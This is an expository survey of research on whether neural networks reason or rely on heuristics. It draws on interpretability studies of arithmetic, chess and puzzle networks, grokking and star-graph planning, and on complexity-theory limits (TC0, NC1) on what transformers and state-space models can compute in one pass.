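# Whether neural networks reason, and whether findings about language models hold for other networks

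## What it would mean for a neural network to reason

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A trained network can therefore answer questions without anyone having specified the steps that lead to the answers, and researchers disagree about what those steps are. One view is that some networks reason, in the sense that they work a problem out. Another is that they match patterns, connecting features of the input with whatever answer went with similar features in training.

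Both sides can cite evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found models using shortcuts to solve visual puzzles. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, but some of the clearest experiments used networks that play chess or solve puzzles.

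### Reasoning and heuristics

Reasoning ordinarily means reaching a conclusion through steps that follow from one another. Neural networks need a stricter definition, because most don't write down any steps, and the steps a language model writes may not affect its answer. A network reasons if it reaches an answer through intermediate results that depend on one another, cause the answer, and come from a procedure that also works on unfamiliar cases. A heuristic is a rule that maps surface features of the input to an answer without computing intermediate results.

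A program could store the sum of every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which is a million entries. It would always be right for those pairs, but it would have no entry for 1,204 + 377.

A program that needs less computation might rely on rules that are right most of the time. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes such a rule for addition. A language model writes a sum from the left, so it has to produce the hundreds digit before the units. The rule predicts the carry into the hundreds from the tens digits alone. In 147 + 293, the tens add to 13, so a carry is certain and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens add to 9, so the carry depends on the units. The rule ignores the units, so it picks 3 or 4 by chance.

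Baeumel and her co-authors put the rule's accuracy on the first digit at 97.4%, since 18 of the 19 possible column sums determine the carry. That figure treats all 19 sums as equally common. With random digits, a column adds to 9 one time in ten, which lowers the rule's accuracy to about 95%. Two small language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, got the first digit right in 94.6% to 98.0% of cases, so their overall scores match the rule only loosely. The stronger evidence for the rule is that the models' errors cluster in exactly the additions whose tens digits add to 9.

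Many partial rules together can produce quite accurate answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the language model Llama-3-8B that each respond to some numerical pattern. One raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. On their account, the model reaches its answer by adding the effects of many such rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

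The schoolbook procedure for addition works from the right and passes each carry to the next column. *ALTA* (2024) describes a version that its developers compiled directly into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformer was right on every test sum from 1 to 50 digits, and it needs N + 2 layers, or successive stages of computation, to add N-digit numbers.

These programs score almost the same on three-digit sums. On twenty-digit sums, the carrying procedure is just as accurate, but the table is useless, and the one-column rule, applied digit by digit, would get the whole answer right less than 40% of the time.

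Trained networks do not always fit one of these descriptions. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer transformers on part of the 500,500 possible sums below 1,000. They reached perfect accuracy on sums they had not seen, and Kruthoff could assign the steps of carrying to separate parts of the network. But similar networks with room for longer inputs, trained on three-digit sums, got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. These networks had the parts of the carrying procedure midway through training, but further training on three-digit sums eroded them. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data made six-digit accuracy nearly perfect. So a network can have intermediate results that cause its answers, and can handle one kind of unfamiliar case, yet fail on another kind that a child would consider the same task.

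In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning more strictly, as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the concepts in a question to those in its answer. The choice of the next step and the decision to stop must both depend on what the earlier steps found. They distinguish this from memorization, which is near-verbatim recall, and from what they call comprehension, which is association. For example, a model asked where Sammy might go to be "where the people were" can pick "populated areas" because the words go together.

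Under this definition, a computation with a fixed number of steps does not count as reasoning, however well it generalises. That comes close to ruling out reasoning within a single run of an ordinary language model before anyone has looked inside it. The looser definition is better in this respect because it leaves the question to experiment. Nwadike and colleagues point out that the same problem can require reasoning from one network but not from another, and any definition has to account for this. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by rote.

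### Whether there is a dividing line

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, internally represents future moves and depends on these representations. Erik Jenner and p.b., an author on the forum LessWrong, then debated what this finding meant and what counts as a heuristic.

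Jenner places networks on a continuous range from a literal look-up table to a brute-force search that tries every line of play and uses no rules of thumb. Jenner thinks Leela is far from both ends and that no particular point between them marks the start of reasoning. p.b. expects a turning point, because a pattern matcher improves by storing more while a general procedure needs little stored knowledge. A network that is acquiring the procedure should therefore at some stage discard what it had stored. Something similar happens in small networks trained on toy tasks, which begin to get unseen examples right long after memorising their training examples. Researchers call this grokking. p.b. doubts that it happened in Leela. Jenner largely agrees about Leela, expecting most of its weights to hold knowledge and patterns, so they disagree mainly over whether reasoning and pattern matching differ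 in kind.

p.b. proposed a thought experiment. Train a network both to choose moves and to say whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but remove one tactical pattern from the checkmate examples only. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate by following its own moves to the end; a pattern matcher could not. Jenner replied that the outcome would depend on how narrow the missing pattern was, and on how much machinery the two outputs share.

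Jenner also described a series of increasingly general patterns a network might learn. Suppose the training data include a bishop that drops back to h6 and blocks a rook's checkmate on h4. A network might learn only that case, or the same block with the rook on h3, or on any square of the file, or against any rook checkmate, or even the analogous defence of a trapped queen. None of these steps looks like a boundary. This seems the better picture for designing experiments, because one can measure how far a network generalises; Kruthoff's adding networks fall somewhere in the middle. p.b.'s turning point remains a real prediction about training, but testing it properly requires control over the training data.

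Look-ahead and search, two terms from game programming, also need careful use. Look-ahead means using a representation of future moves or states to choose the present one. Search means generating several possible continuations, evaluating them and choosing among them. A network would be looking ahead without searching if it followed one promising line of moves and fell back on a safe-looking move when that line ended badly. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead for the chess network Leela, though *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives evidence that Leela considers several lines.

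Planning means forming a sequence of future actions, evaluating its consequences and acting on it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a definition of this kind for a puzzle-solving network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They drop an older requirement that the system contain an explicit model of its world, because they are testing whether a network without one can plan.

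### Four questions that people run together

A claim that some network reasons, or doesn't, may be an answer to any of these:

- Are its answers right?
- Does the procedure behind them work on unfamiliar cases?
- Do intermediate results cause the answers?
- If the network writes out its steps, does the text report how it reached the answer?

A system can meet one criterion for reasoning and fail another. A look-up table can give correct answers without generalising to new cases. Kruthoff's networks carried digits internally without writing out the steps. Nwadike and colleagues note that the physicist Stephen Hawking's reasoning did not suffer when he lost his speech. The absence of written steps is therefore no evidence that a network isn't reasoning. Fluent text is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model could produce the text and the answer by separate processes.

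Much of the public disagreement is between people who care about different items on this list. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise nobody knows when to trust the next answer. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that the written steps mostly help a model retrieve something close to a solution from its training, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. He does not dispute that the models get results, so his hypothesis and Bubeck's remark could both be correct.

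### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can do well on a test without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and do badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these cases to argue that researchers readily discount a language model's good scores but seldom ask whether a bad score hides an ability.

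A network's performance on a test may misrepresent its ability to reason for ordinary reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the format of the prompt and how software splits text into tokens, and notes that human volunteers often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy overstated models' abstract reasoning on puzzles in text form and understated it on the same puzzles as images. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network whose learned preferences override its look-ahead.

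Long addition shows how hard it can be to judge whether a network is reasoning. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 a hundred sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake were common: misaligning the two numbers, and mishandling a carry in a column adding to 9 or 10. Together they accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The carrying mistakes looked independent of one another. If each column adding to 9 or 10 has a probability *p* of going wrong, a sum with *n* such columns avoids carrying mistakes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A person who knows the procedure but sometimes slips would produce this pattern, but so would a network using a shortcut that is nearly accurate enough for those columns, so the scores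 are not enough to distinguish the two.

People take shortcuts too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. People averaged 71%. Many said that soup on the table gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove. They did better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64%) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%), although the geometry is the same. Models had trouble with similar scenarios, though the strongest, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), scored above the human average. Lupyan had earlier found that people who can state the rule for even numbers still call 798 "less even" than 400.

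Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. They concede that behaviour alone cannot establish this, because a general ability applied unevenly would produce much the same results. Their stronger evidence is that neurons sensitive to a scenario's particular content accounted for most of the models' resemblance to people, though nobody can run that experiment on the human participants. The study does rule out the common inference that failure on a reworded problem is enough to set a model apart from a person, although such failure does count against a fully general procedure.

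### The networks and how they learned

A language model takes text split into tokens (words, parts of words or groups of digits) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and then a block called an MLP processes each position separately. In an ordinary transformer, one run from input to output, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers, so it has the same number of sequential stages for a hard question as for an easy one. The basic training consists of predicting text in a very large collection of writing.

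Reasoning models are language models trained further to write a long chain of thought, the text that comes before the final answer. Each token becomes input to the next forward pass, so a model can do more work in sequence by writing more. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model. Olmo-3's developers released its intermediate versions, which show the usual stages of training after text prediction. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked.

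Leela is also a transformer, with the 64 squares of the board in place of tokens. It has a shared body with two outputs. The policy network gives a probability for each legal move, and the value network predicts a win, draw or loss. In normal play, an external program, Monte Carlo tree search, calls the network repeatedly to explore different lines. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the policy network alone, which picks its move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the site Lichess. Its developers trained it to imitate games that an earlier model had produced with tree search, so it learned entirely from the results of search without searching during its own training.

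A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly and carries a memory from one run to the next. Bush and colleagues studied one called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which has three layers and runs them three times before each action. It plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The DRC learned to play over 250 million steps of model-free reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward, without an explicit model of the game.

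### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from activations, such as whether a column of a sum receives a carry. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A probe can also compute part of the answer itself, so careful studies include a baseline. Jenner and colleagues' probe was 92% accurate on the chess network Leela and 15% accurate on a copy with random weights.

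Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input. Nikankin and colleagues used it to find which components of Llama-3-8B matter for 226 − 68. One component at a time, they swapped in activations from an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers shifted. A large shift shows that the answer depends on the component's activation, but doesn't show what the component computes. Using a different second input may also identify different components.

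Ablation removes a part of the network or sets it to zero. When Kruthoff ablated the last block of the adding networks, sums without carries stayed mostly right, but digits that needed a carried one usually came out exactly one too low. This error links the block to carrying. A drop in accuracy alone is much weaker evidence, because damage can spread for reasons unrelated to the task, and a small drop may only mean that another part compensated.

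Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour in a predicted way. Bush and colleagues used it to make the DRC form and carry out plans that the researchers had chosen. Success shows that the direction can control the network, though a large enough change to the activations might work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Failure is harder to interpret because the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction.

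*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) illustrates the gap between reading a value from a model's activations and showing that the model uses it. Probes could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3 about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the carries as it should have. Dalton then built 64 pairs of sums in which flipping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and patched the activations just before the model worked on that column. The predicted answer never appeared. A more elaborate method, which learns which part of an activation to swap, produced that answer in 12.5% of cases for the final model and 1.6% for the earliest version. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model spreads the carry over many places or Dalton intervened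 in the wrong ones.

### From one network to another

Jenner and colleagues write that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Leela, the chess network they studied, and language models are both transformers, but their architectures differ. In Leela, every square can exchange information with every other, and the network produces a move in one pass. A language model reads from left to right and runs a new pass for each token. Leela was trained to imitate the results of search, while a language model is first trained to predict text. Chess also has exact rules and may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

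In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another. A mechanism might do the same job in two models, or emerge at the same point in training, but occupy a different position or connect differently to other parts. Trott compared small language models from the Pythia family, including copies that differed only in their random starting weights. Even among these similar models, attention heads that attend to the previous token developed at very similar points in training, but their positions in the network matched less well. If researchers find look-ahead in Leela but not in some language model, the architecture, the training or the task could be responsible. To find out which, they would need a comparison that changes one of them while holding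 the others fixed.

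## What each architecture can compute in one pass

Mathematicians can compare architectures without training any networks by working out what each could compute with the best possible weights. Much of the comparison depends on depth. Each transformer layer performs a fixed number of sequential operations, and a longer input adds positions to process in parallel but no more layers. If a problem needs a chain of dependent steps that grows with the input, a single forward pass has too few layers once the input is long enough.

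Some tasks that look sequential don't need such a chain. Long addition does not by itself require a deep network, although people add from right to left and the compiled transformer in *ALTA* needed two more layers than there were digits. The carry into a column is 1 exactly when some column to its right adds to 10 or more and every column in between adds to at least 9. A network could therefore check all the candidate columns at once.

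### The class TC0

To determine which problems need depth, researchers compare networks with circuits, which are wiring diagrams of simple gates. These gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits can solve it at every input length *n* under two conditions. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and the longest path from input to output must have the same length for every *n*. TC0 contains some substantial computations, such as multiplying two long numbers or sorting a list.

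William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Their proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention compares every position with every other, and depth-3 circuits can compute all the comparisons in parallel. The layer then adds up *n* numbers, which majority gates can do in some fixed depth *a*. For a transformer with *d* layers, the whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*, which does not depend on *n*.

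Their follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), tightened the result by showing that a very simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length. Without such a procedure, the circuits could have the answers to difficult problems wired into them.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps two at a time. The swaps are 1 with 3, 3 with 5, 1 with 2, and 2 with 5. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, BCEDA and BAEDC.

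A recurrent network can track five shuffled cups one swap at a time. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so the network's memory needs to hold one of 120 values, and the network makes the same kind of update after every swap. A million swaps need no more memory than four, because the network runs once per swap.

A transformer receives all the swaps together and has to combine them in parallel. It could start by combining them in pairs. The first two swaps move whatever is in position 1 to position 5, and the last two move whatever is in position 5 to position 2, so cup A ends in position 2. Pairs combine into fours and fours into eights, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. That is far fewer than one round per swap, but the number of rounds still grows with *n*, while a transformer's depth is fixed.

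Problems that circuits can solve in this way, with two-input gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of *n*, make up the class NC1, which contains all of TC0. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking permutations of five or more objects is NC1-complete, which means that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If a fixed-depth transformer with limited precision could follow five cups for every *n*, the cup problem would be in TC0, and so would everything else in NC1. So no such transformer exists unless TC0 equals NC1. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following a fixed number of objects through a video is also in NC1, provided they move only a little between frames.

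The known counting methods fail with five cups. With two cups, only whether the number of swaps is even or odd matters, because an even number leaves the cups where they started. With three or four, the order of the swaps also matters, but a few rounds of counting still give the answer, and majority gates can do that counting.

### Whether TC0 equals NC1

Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but the question was still open in November 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which appeared that month, still assumes TC0 ≠ NC1 in stating its limits on transformers. ECCC (2026), an archive where complexity theorists post new work, has a proof from 20 November that two memory-limited classes, NL and UL, are equal, but it lists no paper whose title claims to settle whether TC0 equals NC1. The theory headings in *OpenAI Math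 Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, don't include the question either.

It was worth checking because other long-standing questions in the field were settled within weeks of each other. In October, as Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that various problems were hard. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, expects the method behind these proofs to avoid one well-known obstacle to such results. But Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, whose circuits can be much more powerful.

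The October result is the better warning because an unexpected algorithm disproved a hardness assumption that experts trusted. An unexpected fixed-depth method for the cups problem would likewise disprove TC0 ≠ NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still hold, but it would no longer imply that transformers can't solve the cups problem in one pass.

### Networks that only look recurrent

State-space models, such as Mamba, are language models that carry a memory from one token to the next, much as recurrent networks do. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that, despite this memory, the common versions are also in TC0 and so have the same limit as transformers in following the cups.

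The update is simple enough for developers to train these models on all the tokens in parallel, but that simplicity also limits what the models can compute. In a typical design, each step multiplies every number in memory by some factor and adds something from the new token. Over *n* steps, a stored number is multiplied by *n* factors, and a TC0 circuit can compute that product in fixed depth, so processing tokens step by step doesn't let the model compute anything a fixed-depth circuit can't.

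To follow a swap directly, a network has to exchange two stored values. A newer design called Gated DeltaNet can do this, depending on a setting called β, which controls how strongly each step changes the memory. Ignoring its gate and the new information it writes, each step multiplies the memory by the matrix I − β**kk**ᵀ, where **k** is a vector of length 1. With two memory slots and **k** = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps the two values exactly when β = 2, but when β = 1 it replaces both with their average, which erases the information about which was which.

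Setting β = 2 gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track any system with finitely many states, including five cups, even at fixed precision. So what a network can track depends on how it can update its memory, not only on whether it is recurrent.

### More layers, loops and written steps

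A transformer can compute more if its depth can grow with the input, even slowly. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal study graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network of points and links contains a path from one given point to another. Their construction first finds short paths, then repeatedly joins them into paths about twice as long. For *n* points it needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers. Researchers believe no fixed depth is enough. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) connects this belief to a conjecture about clusters of computers. The known methods for solving the problem on such clusters also need a number of rounds proportional to log *n*.

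A looped transformer adds depth without new weights by running the same layers repeatedly, and the number of loops can depend on the input length.

A chain of thought also adds sequential steps. For the cups, a transformer could write down the arrangement after every swap. Each pass would then only have to apply the next swap to the latest arrangement, which takes a fixed amount of work. More generally, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer can simulate any circuit of *T* gates with *T* written steps.

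How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. The following results come from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) and assume precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or proportional to log *n* | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Every linear-time function, but nothing that needs more than about quadratic time |
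| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the polynomial-time result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs. It adds up the machine's earlier movements to find the current position, then finds the symbol the machine last wrote there.

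Loops use their steps more efficiently than chain of thought, since each loop updates the activations at every position while a written step adds a single token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations. It can also do more than chain of thought when both are limited to about log *n* steps, because that many loops are enough to solve graph connectivity, while a transformer that writes that many tokens stays within TC0.

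These gains also depend partly on unproved assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems. So a single pass might be able to do everything that a long chain of thought can, although hardly anyone expects this.

### Precision and attention

The TC0 theorem lets the number of bits per activation grow with the logarithm of the input length. A million tokens would allow about 20 bits, enough to store a position in the text. If the number of bits stays fixed, transformers are limited to a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones. A fixed-precision transformer therefore can't follow even two cups for every *n*, and this limit doesn't depend on any open question.

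More numerical precision doesn't obviously let a transformer compute more than TC0 circuits can. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a result by David Chiang that TC0 circuits can approximate any fixed-depth transformer with ordinary softmax attention to within an exponentially small error. Without some limit on precision, a network could in theory store unlimited information in a single number.

The type of attention also matters. Many proofs use idealised attention, in which a position attends only to the best-matching positions and averages them, whereas real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that transformers with idealised attention and logarithmic precision can do all the tracking that reduces to rounds of counting and overwriting, and that they can do no other tracking if TC0 ≠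 NC1. It is unknown whether softmax transformers can do all the tracking that reduces to these rounds.

Grazzi and colleagues proved that, assuming exact arithmetic, a recurrent network with linear updates and no negative eigenvalues can't tell odd from even. The 2026 paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet of this kind that can, but only because its arithmetic rounds. Real computers also round, which is a good reason to check what number format an impossibility result assumes before reading much into it.

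### Short problems and fixed boards

All of these limits concern the worst case over every input length, so a transformer could still be right on nearly all swap sequences, or on every sequence up to some length. That length can be large, because doubling it requires only a few extra layers. For connectivity, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that some transformer with *d* layers handles every graph of up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60. The TC0 theorem therefore probably doesn't explain why a deep language model fails on a ten-step puzzle.

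The same formula gives less than one point for 15 layers, the depth of the chess network Leela, so it guarantees nothing there. It doesn't rule anything out either, since a theorem about growing inputs reveals little about a board that always has 64 squares. Depth still limits how many results can depend on one another in a single pass. If Leela worked out one move per layer, it could follow a line for at most 15 moves, or fewer if some layers were used for other things. But one layer might cover several moves with a stored pattern, so 15 isn't a firm limit on look-ahead.

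Leela also has the advantage of being given the board position. A language model that reads a game as a list of moves must first work out where the pieces are, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* shows that this can be as hard as tracking the five cups.

The Sokoban network, the DRC, runs three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layer applications in sequence, compared with Leela's 15. Counting layers per move gives an incomplete comparison, though, because the DRC keeps its memory from one move to the next. By its twentieth move, it has had 180 layer applications in which to develop a plan, while Leela's policy network computes each move afresh.

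The theorems also don't cover learning. They show that some setting of the weights would work, but training may never find it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that transformers learn a general method for connectivity only with the right training data. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found that leading models of 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did no better than chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, even on problems where each update only adds a number to a variable. Those problems are inside TC0, so the limit that the cups illustrate can't explain the models' failure.

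## Networks trained from scratch on tasks with a known solution

Researchers train small networks from random weights on puzzles with known solutions to see what the networks learn. They generate every training example themselves, which nobody can do for a language model trained on much of the web, so they can hold back particular cases. Because they know the solution, they also know which intermediate results to look for inside the network.

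This control lets researchers separate three explanations of a good score. A network that has memorised its training examples fails on new ones. One that relies on a shortcut does well on new examples similar to the training ones but fails where the shortcut and the correct procedure give different answers. One that has learned the procedure should get those cases right as well.

### From memorising to a general procedure

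In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

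The final network turns each number into angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. It then combines the values for *a* and *b* using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines, which gives the angle for the sum. The network gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct.

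A single frequency would separate the candidate answers poorly. At *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five from the output sharply increased the network's error, and that removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%.

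They also followed these frequencies through training. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it built the trigonometric procedure, although its results on unseen pairs hardly changed. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when it lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, made the network discard them. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never began to generalise.

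This is close to p.b.'s prediction, in the debate about the chess network Leela, that a network which acquires a general procedure should at some point discard what it had stored. But the change inside the network was much more gradual than the change in its test scores, and it depended on how the researchers trained the network. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, without the delay.

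The result extends beyond transformers trained on symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delayed generalisation in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, when images represented the numbers. That network also used trigonometric identities.

### Climbing a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that needs more steps that depend on earlier ones than modular addition does. A six-layer transformer received a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node tree, along with the root and a goal, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of trees it had not seen.

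The network works backwards from the goal. Every node has only one parent, so this is easier than starting at the root and having to choose between branches. The first layer attaches each node's parent to that node. Each of the next five layers can then move one step up the tree, starting from the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing the output of one layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that point in the climb. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should make no difference. The swap made almost no difference for goals up to five steps away.

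For longer paths, the network climbs the tree from several nodes at once. It stores the partial paths at input positions it no longer uses for anything else, such as commas, and then joins them. Patching those positions with activations from other trees had little or no effect on paths of up to five steps but a large effect on longer ones. The network also has a fallback heuristic, which favours child nodes that have children of their own. It therefore reasons about some goals and partly guesses about others, so a single answer to whether the network reasons would not cover both cases.

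### Star graphs

Random trees contain both near and distant goals, so Brinkmann's network trained on easy cases as well as hard ones. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the easy cases and tested whether a network can discover a procedure when every training problem needs the same number of steps and the examples give only the final answer.

The puzzles use star graphs, which have a source in the middle and several branches of equal length. Suppose the source is node 7 and the branches are 2–9–4, 5–1–8 and 3–6–0. The network receives the nine links in random order (9–4, 7–3, 1–8 and so on), followed by the source and a target, say 8. It must answer 5, the first node on the path from 7 to 8, without writing anything else beforehand.

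The network can't identify the correct node from the part of the graph near the source, because nodes 2, 5 and 3 have two links each, their branches are equally long, and every graph has new random numbers. It has to connect 8 to 1 and 1 to 5 before it can tell that 5 is correct. The depth *m* is the number of nodes on a branch, here three. Xu and colleagues left out depth 2 because the answer would be the node linked to the target.

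With *k* branches, a network that picks one of the source's neighbours at random is right 1/*k* of the time. The researchers therefore rescale accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. They credit a model with latent planning capacity at depth *m* if its skill is significantly above 0 with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. The threshold is a score that a guesser would reach at most once in 100,000 tries. A model can reach it without being good at the task. On 100 test graphs with ten branches, 26 correct answers are enough.

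| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | From scratch, final answers only | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, final answers only | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, final answers only | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuning, final answers only | 5 |
| Best fine-tuned models, on graphs deeper than they trained on | Fine-tuning, final answers only | 8 |
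| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| The four Qwen models, writing out their steps | Fine-tuning on written steps | 20 (the most tested) |

The small transformer had eight layers. On problems of depth 3, it was perfect with two to five branches but failed with ten. At depth 4, it was at chance with any number of branches. Increasing the network to 16 or 32 layers, or widening it, didn't help.

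Xu and colleagues' small transformer usually began by learning to name any neighbour of the source, which is no better than guessing. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training graphs and never improved on new ones. The modular-addition network also memorised at first, but later learned a general procedure. Xu and colleagues trained their transformer without weight decay, but used dropout, another technique against memorising. A run with weight decay would be a useful check.

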